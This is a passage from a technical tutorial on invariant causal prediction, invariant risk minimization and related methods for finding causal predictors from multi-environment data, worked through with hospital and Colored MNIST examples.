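Only {X1} passes, so ICP outputs X1. The analyst did not need to know the direction of any arrow, or that the hospitals differ in exposure and in the scale of the test.

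With finite data, step 2 needs a statistical test, and Peters and colleagues propose two for linear models. The slower one takes each environment in turn, fits a regression to all the others, predicts Y in the one left out, and checks whether the errors are larger than chance would explain. The faster one fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in every environment.

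The faster test can miss a real difference. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives an example where Y = X1 + noise and X2 = X1 + other noise. In one environment X1 has variance 1 and the noise in X2 has variance 4, and in the other these variances are swapped. The coefficient of Y on X2 is 0.2 in the first environment, 0.8 in the second, and 0.5 when the data are pooled. But the residual Y − 0.5 X2 has the same distribution in both environments, so the faster test accepts {X2} as well as {X1}. These sets have no variable in common, so ICP outputs nothing. The slower test would detect the difference. If the noise in Y has variance 1, a rule for predicting Y from X2 fitted in either environment has a mean squared error of 1.8 in that environment and 3.6 in the other.

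### The guarantee

Let S* be the set of Y's parents. Peters and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every variable in ICP's output belongs to S*. Because S* is invariant, a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. If the test does not reject S*, then S* is one of the sets that ICP intersects, so the output contains only variables in S*.

Testing all 8,192 subsets of 13 variables requires no correction for multiple testing, because the guarantee depends only on the test of S*. Wrongly accepting another set can only remove variables from the intersection.

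ICP also gives a confidence interval for each variable's causal coefficient. For each accepted set, it computes an ordinary confidence interval if the set includes the variable and uses zero if it doesn't, then takes the union across the accepted sets. The resulting intervals cover all the true coefficients simultaneously with probability at least 1 − 2α.

The guarantee limits false claims but doesn't ensure that ICP will find any causal variables. With a single environment, the empty set always passes, so ICP identifies none. In simulations of 100 kinds of linear system, Peters and colleagues found that ICP kept its rate of false claims below the intended 5 per cent, while the rates of all the other methods reached 40 per cent or more. But ICP was best at recovering exactly the right set in only 23 of the 100, while a method that relies on non-Gaussian noise was best in 54.

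### When only one mechanism changes

In the table, the hospitals differed in both exposure and the test's scale. If they differed only in exposure, with s² = 1 at A, s² = 4 at B and c = 1 at both, then both {X1} and {X1, X2} would pass. The regression on {X1, X2} would have coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 and a residual variance of 0.5 at both hospitals. ICP would still output X1, the only variable in both sets. An analyst who preferred the more accurate set would use both variables, and the data would give no evidence against that choice. But that predictor did worse than guessing the average at the hospital with the reversed scale.

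Now suppose only the scale differs, with c = 1 at A, c = 0.5 at B, and s² = 1 at both. Y then has variance 2 at both hospitals, so the empty set passes along with {X1}, and ICP returns no variables.

We cannot conclude from the data that X1 is a cause. As in the earlier Gaussian example with two variables, the data would be exactly the same if Y caused X1 as well as X2. ICP also outputs nothing for the two coin-toss processes of Lin and colleagues, even with the environment labels, because Y equals 1 with probability 1/2 in both environments.

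A change too far upstream has a similar effect. We can replace the breathing test with the dustiness of the patient's job, J, where X1 = J + noise of variance 1. If the hospitals differ only in the variance of J, then Y given J is the same at both (coefficient 1, residual variance 2), and so is Y given X1 (coefficient 1, residual variance 1). Both {J} and {X1} pass, so ICP again outputs nothing. For ICP to show that X1 is needed, some hospital would have to change how exposure depends on the job, for example by handing out masks.

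Peters and colleagues prove that in linear Gaussian models ICP can identify all the parents of Y if there is a separate intervention on each variable other than Y, and each intervention changes that variable's mean or variance. Fewer interventions can be enough. If every other parent has an arrow into the parent that comes last in the causal order, intervening on that last parent alone reveals the whole set, barring coincidences in the coefficients. Intervening on an effect of Y only rules out that effect as a parent.

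### Which sets pass

Patel describes the whole collection of passing sets in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, a preprint. The result uses two conditions on the environments:

- Descendant activation: for every set that contains a descendant of Y, the distribution of Y given the set differs between at least two environments.
- Parent activation: the same is true of every set that lacks at least one of Y's parents.

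If both hold, and nothing acted on Y's mechanism, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all of Y's parents and none of its descendants. The parents are therefore the smallest invariant set, but usually not the only one. Once the parents are known, Y depends only on its own noise, which is independent of all non-descendants of Y. Adding non-descendants, such as the patient's job or height, therefore leaves the distribution of Y unchanged.

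The other half of the theorem, that no further sets pass, follows directly from the two conditions, which come close to assuming it. Patel acknowledges that the conditions state what the environments must reveal and do not derive it from anything weaker. They are still useful because each can fail while the other holds. When only exposure varied, descendant activation failed, so a set containing an effect passed. When only the test's scale varied, parent activation failed, so the empty set passed.

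How much each failure matters depends on how the analyst chooses among the passing sets.

| What differs between A and B | Sets that pass | Intersection (ICP) | Smallest passing set | Passing set with the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure and scale | {X1} | X1 | X1 | X1 |
| Exposure only | {X1}, {X1, X2} | X1 | X1 | X1 and X2 |
| Scale only | Empty set, {X1} | Nothing | Nothing | X1 |

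Choosing the lowest error finds X1 in the last row, where ICP identifies no variables. In the row above, it includes an effect of Y, but this does harm only if c may change later.

Parent activation can fail even when the environments change every parent. Suppose lung damage has a ceiling, and most patients at one hospital have already reached it by smoking. More dust does no further damage to their lungs, so the hospital's data provide little evidence about whether dust is a cause. In Patel's simulations, where parent activation failed because no environment changed the parents, the intersection rule output almost nothing. The overlap between its output and the true parents, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.41 to 0.03.

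Patel also compared the smallest-set rule with the intersection rule on simulated systems with 1,000 variables, of which four were causes of Y and three were its children. A screening step first reduced the candidates to ten. With 2,000 samples, the smallest-set rule found 53 per cent of the causes and named an average of 0.62 wrong variables per run. The intersection rule found 41 per cent and named no wrong variables. The smallest-set rule is fragile because it stops at the first size where any set passes. If it wrongly accepts a set containing just one variable, that error determines the output.

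The intersection rule also named wrong variables, an average of 0.38 per run with 1,000 samples. This happened because the test sometimes rejected the set of true parents, and the proof of the guarantee depends on that set being accepted. Each figure averages only eight runs. With 2,000 samples, a linear version of ICP found half of the causes and named no wrong variables, so Patel's more flexible test gave no improvement here.

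### What the analyst still has to know

Even with environment labels, the analyst needs outside knowledge to justify assuming that nothing acted on Y's own mechanism and that the data include Y's parents.

Suppose hospital B differs from A only in the equation for Y, because a virus there raises the variance of U from 1 to 4. The residual variance given X1 is then 1 at A and 4 at B, so the test rejects {X1}. It also rejects the other three sets. ICP therefore identifies no causal variables, and the analyst learns that an assumption is wrong. If only a few of many environments could have affected Y directly, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting a set when it is invariant across all but that number of environments.

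Every set would also fail if an unrecorded parent had a distribution that differed between hospitals. The result is more misleading if exposure X1 is unrecorded but the job variable J is recorded. If the hospitals differ only in their patients' jobs, {J} passes, the empty set fails, and ICP outputs J. The job causes lung damage only through exposure, so a predictor based on it would go wrong at a hospital whose patients wear masks. Peters and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, any variable ICP wrongly outputs as a parent in this way is still an ancestor of Y and never one of its effects.

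The analyst also has to know how the environment labels arose. Merging two hospitals under one label does no harm except to make differences harder to detect. But splitting the records by something that Y influences can make the distribution of Y given exposure differ between groups, even when exposure affects Y in the same way in each. This happens, for example, if doctors refer patients with serious lung damage to a specialist and the referred patients form one "environment".

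A split that Y cannot influence is valid even without an experiment. Peters and colleagues divided 4,739 American school pupils by whether they lived within ten miles of a four-year college, and looked for the causes of getting a bachelor's degree. Of the 8,192 sets of attributes, 1,565 passed. Only two attributes had 90 per cent confidence intervals that excluded zero. A high test score raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a degree lowered it. The analysis assumes that distance has no direct effect on getting a degree, which is debatable because living at home makes college cheaper. The result also can't be checked against the true causes, because nobody knows them.

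### A test on yeast genes

Peters and colleagues checked ICP against known effects, using activity measurements for 6,170 yeast genes. One environment contained 160 samples of ordinary yeast, and the other contained samples from 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. To judge a claim that gene G affects gene T, they withheld the strain without G from ICP. They counted the claim as correct if T's activity in that strain fell in the top or bottom 1 per cent of its usual range.

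Invariant causal prediction selected eight pairs that could be checked, and six were correct. A randomly chosen pair would be correct 9.2 per cent of the time. For each of four other methods, at most two of the eight highest-ranked pairs were correct.

Eight pairs are few, and the result depended on the settings. With a looser rule for discarding models that fit badly, 9 of 21 pairs were correct. Peters and colleagues set the significance level so that, if the assumptions held, the probability of any false claim would be at most 1 per cent. Two of the eight pairs were scored as wrong, which suggests that some assumption failed, although the check against the withheld strain may have misclassified a true effect. The researchers name nonlinear relations and hidden variables as possible reasons. To keep the computation manageable, they limited ICP to ten preselected genes for each target and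 to sets of at most three, so they could have excluded a real cause before the first test.

### Adding prediction error to the criterion

Newer methods mostly address two weaknesses of ICP: the number of sets to test doubles with every added variable, and the output is often empty. Several look for a predictor that is both accurate and invariant. They use accuracy to choose among the sets that pass the invariance test, as in the last column of the table above.

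EILLS (environment invariant linear least squares), which Fan and colleagues introduced in 2024, minimises the pooled prediction error plus a penalty that is zero when the same coefficients are the least-squares solution in every environment. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb explain that EILLS recovers the causal coefficients only if every set of variables that includes a linearly spurious one has least-squares coefficients that change between environments. A variable is linearly spurious if it correlates with the noise in Y, for example because it is an effect of Y. This condition is a version of descendant activation. EILLS needs no counterpart of parent activation, because leaving out a parent increases the prediction error.

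The requirement about coefficients can fail in simple cases. When only the test's scale varies, from c = 1 to c = 0.5, the coefficient of Y on X2 alone is 0.667 at both hospitals. Predicting Y from X2 with this coefficient gives errors of 0.667 and 1.333. If each hospital contributes the same number of patients, the average error is 1, the same as for X1, so EILLS gives no reason to prefer X1 to X2.

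In 2025, Gu and colleagues published FAIR (focused adversarial invariant regularization), which extends the approach to nonlinear relations. It trains a neural network to predict Y from selected variables, while other networks search for patterns in those variables that correlate with the prediction errors.

Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb use a stricter criterion than EILLS: both the coefficients and the residual variance must be the same in every environment. This excludes X2 in the example above, where the residual variances are 0.667 and 1.333. For two environments, their score for a set S is

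I(S) = (sum of squared differences between the coefficients) + ρ · (difference between the residual variances)²,

and the method chooses the set that minimises

pooled prediction error + γ · I(S) + λ · (number of variables in S).

For hospitals A and B in the first table of this example, with ρ = 1, the score is 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.19 for {X1, X2} and 0 for {X1}. With equal numbers of patients from each hospital, the pooled error is 0.67 for {X1, X2} and 1 for {X1}. If λ is negligible, the method selects {X1} once γ exceeds about 1.7. If the hospitals differed less, γ would have to be larger. If they differed only in exposure, {X1, X2} would also have a score of 0, and no value of γ would remove X2.

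Recovering the parents of Y requires every set that contains a linearly spurious variable to differ between environments in its coefficients or residual variance. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb prove that the method then finds exactly the parents with probability at least 1 − 7/p, where p is the number of variables. For 100 variables, this bound is 93 per cent. The proof also requires suitable penalties, large enough samples in every environment and causal effects that are not too weak.

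In a test on a case much like the one where X2 alone defeats EILLS, with 500 samples per environment and eight irrelevant variables, EILLS frequently selected the effect of Y along with the cause, and ICP also had little power. The case was designed to show the advantage of the paper's own criterion, so we can't tell from it how often such near-ties occur in practice.

### Searching without listing every set

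Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb avoid testing all the sets by writing the problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Here a 1 means that a feature is in the set. The solver first allows fractions between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on what any set in a group can achieve. If that bound is worse than the best result so far, the solver discards the whole group. The solver can also stop early and report how far its answer could be from the optimum. The running time still rises rapidly with the number of variables. A quicker method that adds or removes one variable at a time gave nearly the same estimates in their simulations, but it can't certify that its answer is optimal.

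They also offer a cautious alternative, similar to ICP, for data whose environments may not differ enough. For each variable k, the solver finds the lowest score among all sets that leave out k. If this score is large, every invariant set must include k, so k must be a parent. With hospitals A and B, the sets without X1 are the empty set, which scores 9, and {X2}, which scores 2.6, so X1 is necessary. The sets without X2 include {X1}, which scores 0, so the method leaves open whether X2 is a parent.

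This approach requires one test per variable instead of one per set of variables. A resampling procedure determines how large a score must be, and it keeps the probability of any false claim to about α in large samples. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb report that this test detects more causes than ICP at moderate sample sizes. They attribute part of the gain to comparing coefficients directly, whereas ICP's faster test uses only pooled residuals.

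### Equal errors when a common cause is hidden

The methods described so far compare least-squares fits, which stop being invariant when a hidden variable affects both Y and one of its parents. NegDRO, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead looks for coefficients whose prediction error is the same in every environment.

In the poverty example, the best weight on exposure X1 was 1.5 at one hospital and 1.1 at the other, so ICP rejects {X1}. The predictor bX1 has mean squared error (2 − b)² + (1 − b)² · Var(D) + 1, where D is the part of exposure that poverty does not explain. Because Var(D) differs between the hospitals, the error is the same at both only if b = 1, the causal effect.

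Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb point out that NegDRO assumes that the whole system is linear and that environments differ only by adding something to the variables. A change in the breathing test's scale violates this assumption because it changes a coefficient. NegDRO also estimates coefficients without explicitly selecting variables.

### Two competing roles for each variable

*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) models the unstable relations as well as the stable ones. Its method, BEIR, treats each variable as either a cause of Y or spurious. A cause has one coefficient in the equation for Y, shared by all environments. A spurious variable has its own equation, Xj = μ + αY + noise, with a separate α for each environment. BEIR then computes the probability of each role given the data. For the breathing test at hospitals A and B, the spurious role fits perfectly,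 with α = 1 and α = 0.5.

The conditions for identifying the right roles from the data resemble Patel's. Leaving out causes must change the mean or variance of the unexplained part of Y, and adding spurious variables must introduce a relation whose strength differs between environments. A third condition excludes cases where spurious variables exactly compensate for missing causes. Under certain conditions, the probability that BEIR assigns to the true set approaches 1 as the amount of data grows.

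That result assumes that every variable has some relation to Y. If some are unrelated to Y, the probability spreads over the true set and larger sets that add irrelevant variables to it. Patel describes the same lack of uniqueness. An extended version, BEIR+, therefore also removes variables that don't help predict Y.

BEIR's model is also restrictive because it is linear and Gaussian and treats the causes of Y as independent of one another. The independence assumption would be wrong for dust exposure and smoking if people in dusty jobs smoke more.

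The prior settings can also favour one role. The spurious role needs one coefficient per environment, while the causal role needs only one in total, and Bayesian methods penalise extra coefficients. Zhang, Shen and Zhang give a formula for this preference in a standardised case. If every coefficient has a prior variance of 10 and both roles start out equally likely, the formula favours the causal role by about 3 to 1 with two environments and 100 to 1 with five. With small samples, an analyst should therefore check whether changing the prior variances changes which variables are selected.

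## Learning invariant features with invariant risk minimization

ICP and its successors need a table whose columns are meaningful variables. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, also uses data labelled by environment, but a neural network constructs the features from raw input such as pixels.

### The objective and its shortcut

IRM trains a representation φ and a classifier w together to minimise the total training error,

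sum over environments e of R_e(w ∘ φ),

subject to a constraint: in each training environment, no other classifier applied to φ(X) has a lower error than w.

For hospitals A and B from the previous section, the constraint allows φ(X) to be the exposure X1 but not the test reading X2. The best classifier multiplies X1 by 1 at both hospitals. For X2, the best multiplier is 0.667 at A and 1.111 at B, so no single w is best at both.

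Checking the constraint requires a separate fitting problem in every environment for each candidate φ, which is impractical for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a simpler version, IRMv1. It fixes w at 1, so that φ outputs the prediction itself, and replaces the constraint with a penalty:

sum over e of [ R_e(φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · φ) at w = 1)² ].

The slope measures how multiplying every prediction by a number slightly above 1 would change the error in environment e. It is zero when no rescaling would help. For example, least squares on the pooled data from A and B gives the predictor 0.74 X1 + 0.43 X2. Its slope is +0.29 at A, where smaller predictions would reduce the error, and −0.29 at B, where larger ones would. Pooled least squares only makes the slopes add up to zero. The penalty squares the slopes before adding them, so they can't cancel.

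Arjovsky and colleagues show why penalising the distance between w and each environment's best classifier fails, though it might seem more direct than penalising the slope. If φ(X) = (X1, kX2) and training gradually reduces k, the regression compensates by giving kX2 a larger and larger weight. The distance therefore grows without limit as k approaches zero, then drops to zero when k reaches zero. Gradient descent can't follow this jump, whereas the slope penalty changes smoothly.

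### Only the average has to match

For squared error and cross-entropy, the best classifier outputs the average of Y given the features, so IRM's constraint requires only that this average be the same in every environment. ICP is stricter because it requires the whole distribution of Y given the features to be the same. When a virus raised the variance of the noise in Y at hospital B, ICP rejected every set of features, but IRM would still accept X1, because the average of Y given X1 is the same at both hospitals. If Y is 0 or 1, the two conditions are the same, because the average determines the whole distribution.

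The weaker condition also admits more wrong answers. ICP can only include a variable or leave it out, but φ can mix variables in any proportion, and some mixtures satisfy the constraint by accident. For hospitals A and B, one such mixture is 0.92 X1 + 0.19 X2. If all variables are Gaussian, then at both hospitals the average of Y given this mixture equals the mixture itself. The last column of the table gives the error at a hospital with the reversed scale, c = −1, and the same exposure as A.

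| Predictor | Error at A | Error at B | Error at c = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 X1 + 0.43 X2 (ERM) | 0.54 | 0.81 | 2.73 |
| 0.92 X1 + 0.19 X2 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 1.52 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

IRM would choose the mixture over X1 because the mixture has lower training error. At the reversed hospital, the mixture does better than ERM but worse than X1. A test as strict as ICP's would reject the mixture because its residual variance differs between A and B.

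The accident is possible because there are only two hospitals. For a linear predictor, each environment contributes one quadratic equation in the weights, which Arjovsky and colleagues picture as an ellipsoid. With two weights, the ellipses for A and B meet at X1, at the predictor that is always zero, and at two other points, one of which is the mixture. A third hospital with c = 2 and the same exposure as A would exclude the mixture, because the best multiplier for it there is 0.90.

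Arjovsky and colleagues prove a general version for linear models. Suppose there are d inputs and φ keeps r independent features. If φ satisfies the constraint in more than d − r + d/r sufficiently varied training environments, then it satisfies the constraint in all environments. The data need not be Gaussian, and the inputs can be mixtures of causes and effects.

### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to test IRM on images. They generated each image as follows:

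1. Take a handwritten digit and give it a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for 5–9.
2. Flip the label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. Choose a colour, red for 1 and green for 0, that matches the final label except with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

The digit's shape therefore predicts the label 75 per cent of the time everywhere, so in training it is a weaker signal than colour.

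| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The model trained with IRM used little of the colour information, even though nobody had specified that colour was the unreliable feature. In the MCOLOR comparison, IRM also worked when colour was the feature to keep.

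The score somewhat overstates how well IRM performs. As Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's training settings partly by its accuracy in the test environment, and chose ERM's arbitrarily. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks per method with random settings and squared loss, and IRM still had a much lower test loss than ERM. But when they selected the network that did best on IRM's training objective, much as someone without test data would have to, its test loss was notably higher than that of always predicting zero.

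### How many environments the linear case needs

Rosenfeld and colleagues gave the first formal analysis of IRM for classification, using the model from the first section in which the label y (1 or −1) generates both groups of features, here called invariant (z_c) and environmental (z_e):

z_c = y · μ_c + noise with variance σ_c²,
z_e = y · μ_e + noise with variance σ_e².

Only μ_e and σ_e² depend on the environment. The network's input is x = f(z_c, z_e), where f mixes the features without losing information. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each of E training environments to separate flaws in the objective from sampling problems.

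Suppose f and φ are linear, and let d_e be the number of environmental features. If E is greater than d_e, IRM's solution is, except in degenerate cases, the best predictor that uses only z_c. If E is at most d_e and the vectors μ_e are linearly independent, some φ that uses z_e satisfies the constraint and gives a lower training error than that predictor, so minimising the objective yields a predictor that relies on z_e.

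The threshold comes from counting equations. Consider a weighted sum of the environmental features, p · z_e, where the weight vector p has length 1. Given y, this sum has mean y(p · μ_e) and variance σ_e². For two Gaussian groups, the best classifier multiplies the sum by 2(p · μ_e)/σ_e². The sum satisfies IRM's constraint if this number is the same in every environment, so that

p · μ_e = m · σ_e² for some constant m.

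This gives one equation per environment. The unknowns are the d_e entries of p and the constant m, and fixing the length of p removes one degree of freedom, leaving d_e. A solution generally exists if there are at most d_e environments, and generally doesn't if there are more.

For example, let z_e be the greenness and brightness of a photograph's background, and let z_c be a single feature with μ_c = 1. All noise variances are 1, and the two labels are equally common. μ_e is (2, 0) in one training environment, (0, 2) in the other, and (−2, 0) in the test environment. The weights p = (0.71, 0.71) give p · μ_e = 1.41 in both training environments, so the best multiplier for the weighted sum p · z_e is 2.83 in both.

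| Features used | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| z_c | 84% | 84% |
| Background sum | 92% | 8% |
| Both | 96% | 28% |

All three rows satisfy the constraint in training, and IRM selects the last because it has the lowest error. The second row illustrates another of their theorems: when the background is informative enough, a predictor that ignores the invariant features can satisfy the constraint and have lower training error than the invariant predictor. A third training environment with μ_e = (2, 2) would rule out the last two rows, because p · μ_e there would be 2.83 instead of 1.41, and no other p works for all three environments.

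Photographs may differ in hundreds of ways unrelated to the object, but datasets rarely have hundreds of labelled environments, so Rosenfeld and colleagues expect E to be far below d_e in practice. Their threshold is still lower than that of Arjovsky and colleagues, which grows with the number of pixels when φ keeps only a few features.

### Nonlinear features

Counting equations no longer helps when φ can be any nonlinear function, because φ can then treat different regions of the input differently. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that does this. In high dimensions, for each label, nearly all the values of z_e from one environment lie inside a ball around their mean. If z_e lies inside one of the balls for the training environments, the predictor uses only z_c. Otherwise, it uses all the features with the weights that ERM would give them.

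On the training data, this predictor is almost indistinguishable from the ideal one. With noise of variance 1, the share of training cases outside the balls is at most about

exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8),

where ε, a number above 1, sets the size of the balls. For d_e = 1,000 and ε = 1.5, this is about 3 in 100 trillion. IRM's penalty shrinks with the square of this share, so it is practically zero too.

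In a new environment whose mean is far enough from all the training means, almost every case falls outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like ERM. If the correlation between z_e and the label also reverses strongly enough, the predictor misclassifies about 97 per cent of cases. Training environments that covered the whole range of possible environments would prevent this, but Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ERM should then do just as well.

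The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and that IRM's objective barely penalises it, but not that gradient descent would find it. A network that learned to ignore the background inside the balls might well ignore it outside them too. But we can't tell from the training loss whether it does, and nothing in the objective favours a network that does. In large benchmark comparisons, plain ERM has generally performed about as well as IRM and similar methods.

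### When errors cancel in the penalty

Another weakness of IRMv1 is that it checks only whether a single multiplier would improve the predictions. Kamath and colleagues demonstrate this by reducing Colored MNIST to two bits. The label Y, the shape X1 and the colour X2 are each 1 or −1. Shape differs from the label in 10 per cent of cases, while colour differs from it in 20 per cent in one training environment and 25 per cent in the other. Shape therefore predicts the label better than colour in both environments, unlike in the original task.

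IRM with an unrestricted classifier predicts 0.8 X1, as intended. IRMv1 with a very large λ predicts 0.956 X1 when shape and colour agree and 0.294 X1 when they disagree. The table compares these multiples of X1 with those that match the true average of Y.

| Case | Prediction | True average, first environment | True average, second environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour agree | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
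| Shape and colour disagree | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

The predictor is overconfident when the two agree and underconfident when they disagree. Scaling all predictions up would improve the second case and worsen the first by the same amount, so the slope is zero in both environments. But the true averages differ between environments, so the predictor isn't invariant in IRM's intended sense.

When colour mismatches the label 90 per cent of the time, half the mean squared error is 0.18 for 0.8 X1, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for IRMv1. IRMv1's penalty makes its predictor rely more on colour than ERM does. Adding training environments doesn't help if colour mismatches the label in less than 28 per cent of cases in each. All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers because they all follow the shape, so the penalty harms confidence but not accuracy. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural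 networks on the corresponding images, IRMv1 and ERM had similar test losses, so the harm was smaller than the exact calculation suggests.

Sampling noise can also make IRM fail. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRM works and changed each mismatch rate by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might. With the strict version of the constraint, IRM then found only the predictor that always outputs zero. A moderate λ tolerates such noise, but they know of no principled way to choose it.

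### When shape settles the label

In Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong and the colour follows the wrong label, so colour carries information about the label that shape doesn't. People usually label photographs by looking at the object, so its shape contains all the information the image has about the label. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) call invariant features such as shape partially informative in the first case and fully informative in the second. They cite earlier experiments in which IRM far outperformed ERM on the original Colored MNIST but did no better on a version with fully informative shapes.

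A small example based on theirs shows why. Shape s and background b are each 0 or 1, the label equals s, and b usually matches s. The rule "output 1 if s + 0.8b is above 0.9" makes no mistakes on any mix of these cases, so it is optimal in every training environment and satisfies IRM's constraint when the loss counts mistakes. Adding environments of the same kind can't exclude it. But if a new photograph has b = 2, a more extreme background than any in training, s + 0.8b is at least 1.6 and the rule outputs 1 regardless of the shape.

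Arjovsky and colleagues argued that ERM has a good chance of success when the label follows exactly from the input, because a predictor that is always right is invariant. They added that this could require data from many environments. In the example, even infinitely many environments are not enough if b never exceeds 1 in any of them.

Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which favours the representation that carries the least information among those that predict equally well. The score s takes two values and carries 1 bit, while s + 0.8b takes four values and carries 1.47 bits if the background matches the shape 90 per cent of the time. Both classify the training data perfectly, so the bottleneck selects s.

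"Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization" proves that a linear classifier trained with both the invariance constraint and the bottleneck generalises to new environments, whether the invariant features are fully or partially informative about the label. The proof requires the invariant features in new environments to take only values that also occur in training. Without that condition, no algorithm can guarantee generalisation. If every training object scores below −1 or above 1 on some measure of shape, the data don't determine the label of an object that scores 0.3. Linear regression doesn't need this condition, because a straight line fitted in one range also determines the predictions outside it.

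### What newer methods hold fixed

Some alternatives to IRM require a predictor's average loss, rather than the average of Y, to be the same in every environment. One of them, risk extrapolation (REx), penalises differences in average loss between environments. Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) show in *Weighted Risk Invariance* that this can penalise the right predictor when some cases are harder to predict than others. Suppose the best causal predictor of a disease errs on 10 per cent of smokers and 2 per cent of non-smokers. If half the patients at one hospital smoke and a tenth at another, its error rates are 6 and 2.8 per cent, even though its prediction for each patient is the best possible from the causal features.

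Wong and colleagues correct for this by weighting each case by how common its invariant features are in the other environment. Smokers then have a total weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 at both hospitals and non-smokers a total weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the weighted errors are equal. The weights depend on the invariant features, which aren't known in advance, so the algorithm alternates between estimating their distribution and fitting the predictor. The algorithm's guarantee for linear regression requires more environments than spurious dimensions, the same threshold Rosenfeld and colleagues found. IRM doesn't compare losses this way, but Wong and colleagues find that it needs more data when the distribution of the invariant features varies.

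*On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, September 2026) examines a different objective, which some researchers use to design interpretable networks. Maximal coding rate reduction rewards representations that spread out the data as a whole while keeping each class compact. The paper considers a stable feature that always equals the label and a background feature that differs from the label with probability δ. With the coding precision set to 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the paper's formulas give scores of 0.511, the maximum, for the stable feature and 0.477 for the background feature. If δ then changes to 0.99, a classifier trained on the background feature is wrong 99 per cent of the time.

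Zhou and colleagues also tried adding invariance by requiring the same coding operator to be optimal in every training environment. The background feature satisfies this requirement and can still fail almost completely. IRM with cross-entropy loss instead compares the average label given the feature across environments. If δ is 0.01 in one environment and 0.02 in another, the average label when the background indicates a 1 is 0.99 in the first and 0.98 in the second, so with enough data the background feature would fail IRM's test.

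For language models, researchers often create the environments artificially. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, study distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the predictions of a larger "teacher". They had another language model paraphrase each training text in several styles while keeping its meaning and label, and treated the versions as environments. They weight each text by exp(−D/τ), where D measures how much the teacher's predictions vary between versions and τ is a setting, so the student learns mostly from texts on which the teacher is consistent. This method had the highest accuracy in 15 of 16 tests on shifted data. On average, it improved on standard distillation by 4.3 percentage points in judging whether one sentence follows from another and by 14.9 points in question answering.

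Kannangara and Dutta conclude that consistent predictions rely on causal features, but they build this conclusion into their definitions. They define the causal part of the teacher's prediction as its average over the paraphrases and the spurious part as the deviation from that average, so any signal that paraphrasing leaves unchanged counts as causal. Suppose the teacher answers "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains a negation. A paraphrase that preserves the meaning will usually keep the negation, so the teacher's answer stays the same, D is zero, and the student learns the shortcut at full weight. The gains are evidence that the student performs better on those test sets, but not that it relies on causal features.

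### Recovering the hidden variables

All these methods look for a good predictor. Causal representation learning has the harder aim of recovering the hidden variables behind the data, such as an object's shape and the direction of the light. An analyst could then treat them as measured variables and apply ICP or a causal graph. Unlabelled images alone don't determine these variables, as in the earlier problem from Locatello and colleagues. If z1 and z2 are independent standard Gaussians, the mixtures (z1 + z2)/√2 and (z1 − z2)/√2 fit the images as well as z1 and z2 do.

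Interventions can rule out the mixtures. Suppose a second set of images comes from a setting where only the variance of z1 has changed, to 4. The true factors are still independent, but the two mixtures now have a correlation of 0.6. If the images are linear functions of the factors, only the true factors, up to their order and scale, are uncorrelated in both sets. With three factors, changing z1 alone would still leave z2 and z3 interchangeable with mixtures of each other, so one of them has to change in another setting. When the hidden variables cause one another, they are already dependent, so the analyst instead looks for the description in which each intervention changes only one equation. If the images are nonlinear functions of the factors, changing one variance is generally not enough, and proofs need stronger interventions or limits on the function.

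A learner can also use paired views to separate factors such as the positions of a lamp and a camera. Suppose a photographer takes two pictures of the same scene and moves only the lamp in between. If a representation has a separate coordinate for each factor, only one coordinate changes, but if its coordinates mix the factors, both change. The learner can therefore look for the representation in which the fewest coordinates change within each pair, even if nobody recorded what the photographer moved. This separates only factors that change independently of one another in some pairs, so if the lamp and the camera always move together, the learner can't tell their effects apart.

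An analyst can also restrict the mixing function, the function that turns the factors into the data. If it is linear and the factors are independent and uniform instead of Gaussian, a single environment is enough. The mixtures (z1 + z2)/√2 and (z1 − z2)/√2 are then uncorrelated but not independent, because when the first is at its maximum, both factors are at theirs and the second must be zero. The same reasoning gave the direction of an arrow in the earlier example with uniform noise. This approach works when a few microphones record overlapping voices, because the mixing is close to linear. A camera turns objects and light into pixels in a far more complicated way, so a proof that assumes linear mixing doesn't apply to photographs.

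Even when a method identifies the factors, it returns them unnamed and in an arbitrary order. Someone still has to work out which factor represents shape, for example by varying each one and looking at the resulting images.

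## How many environments are needed, and how different they must be

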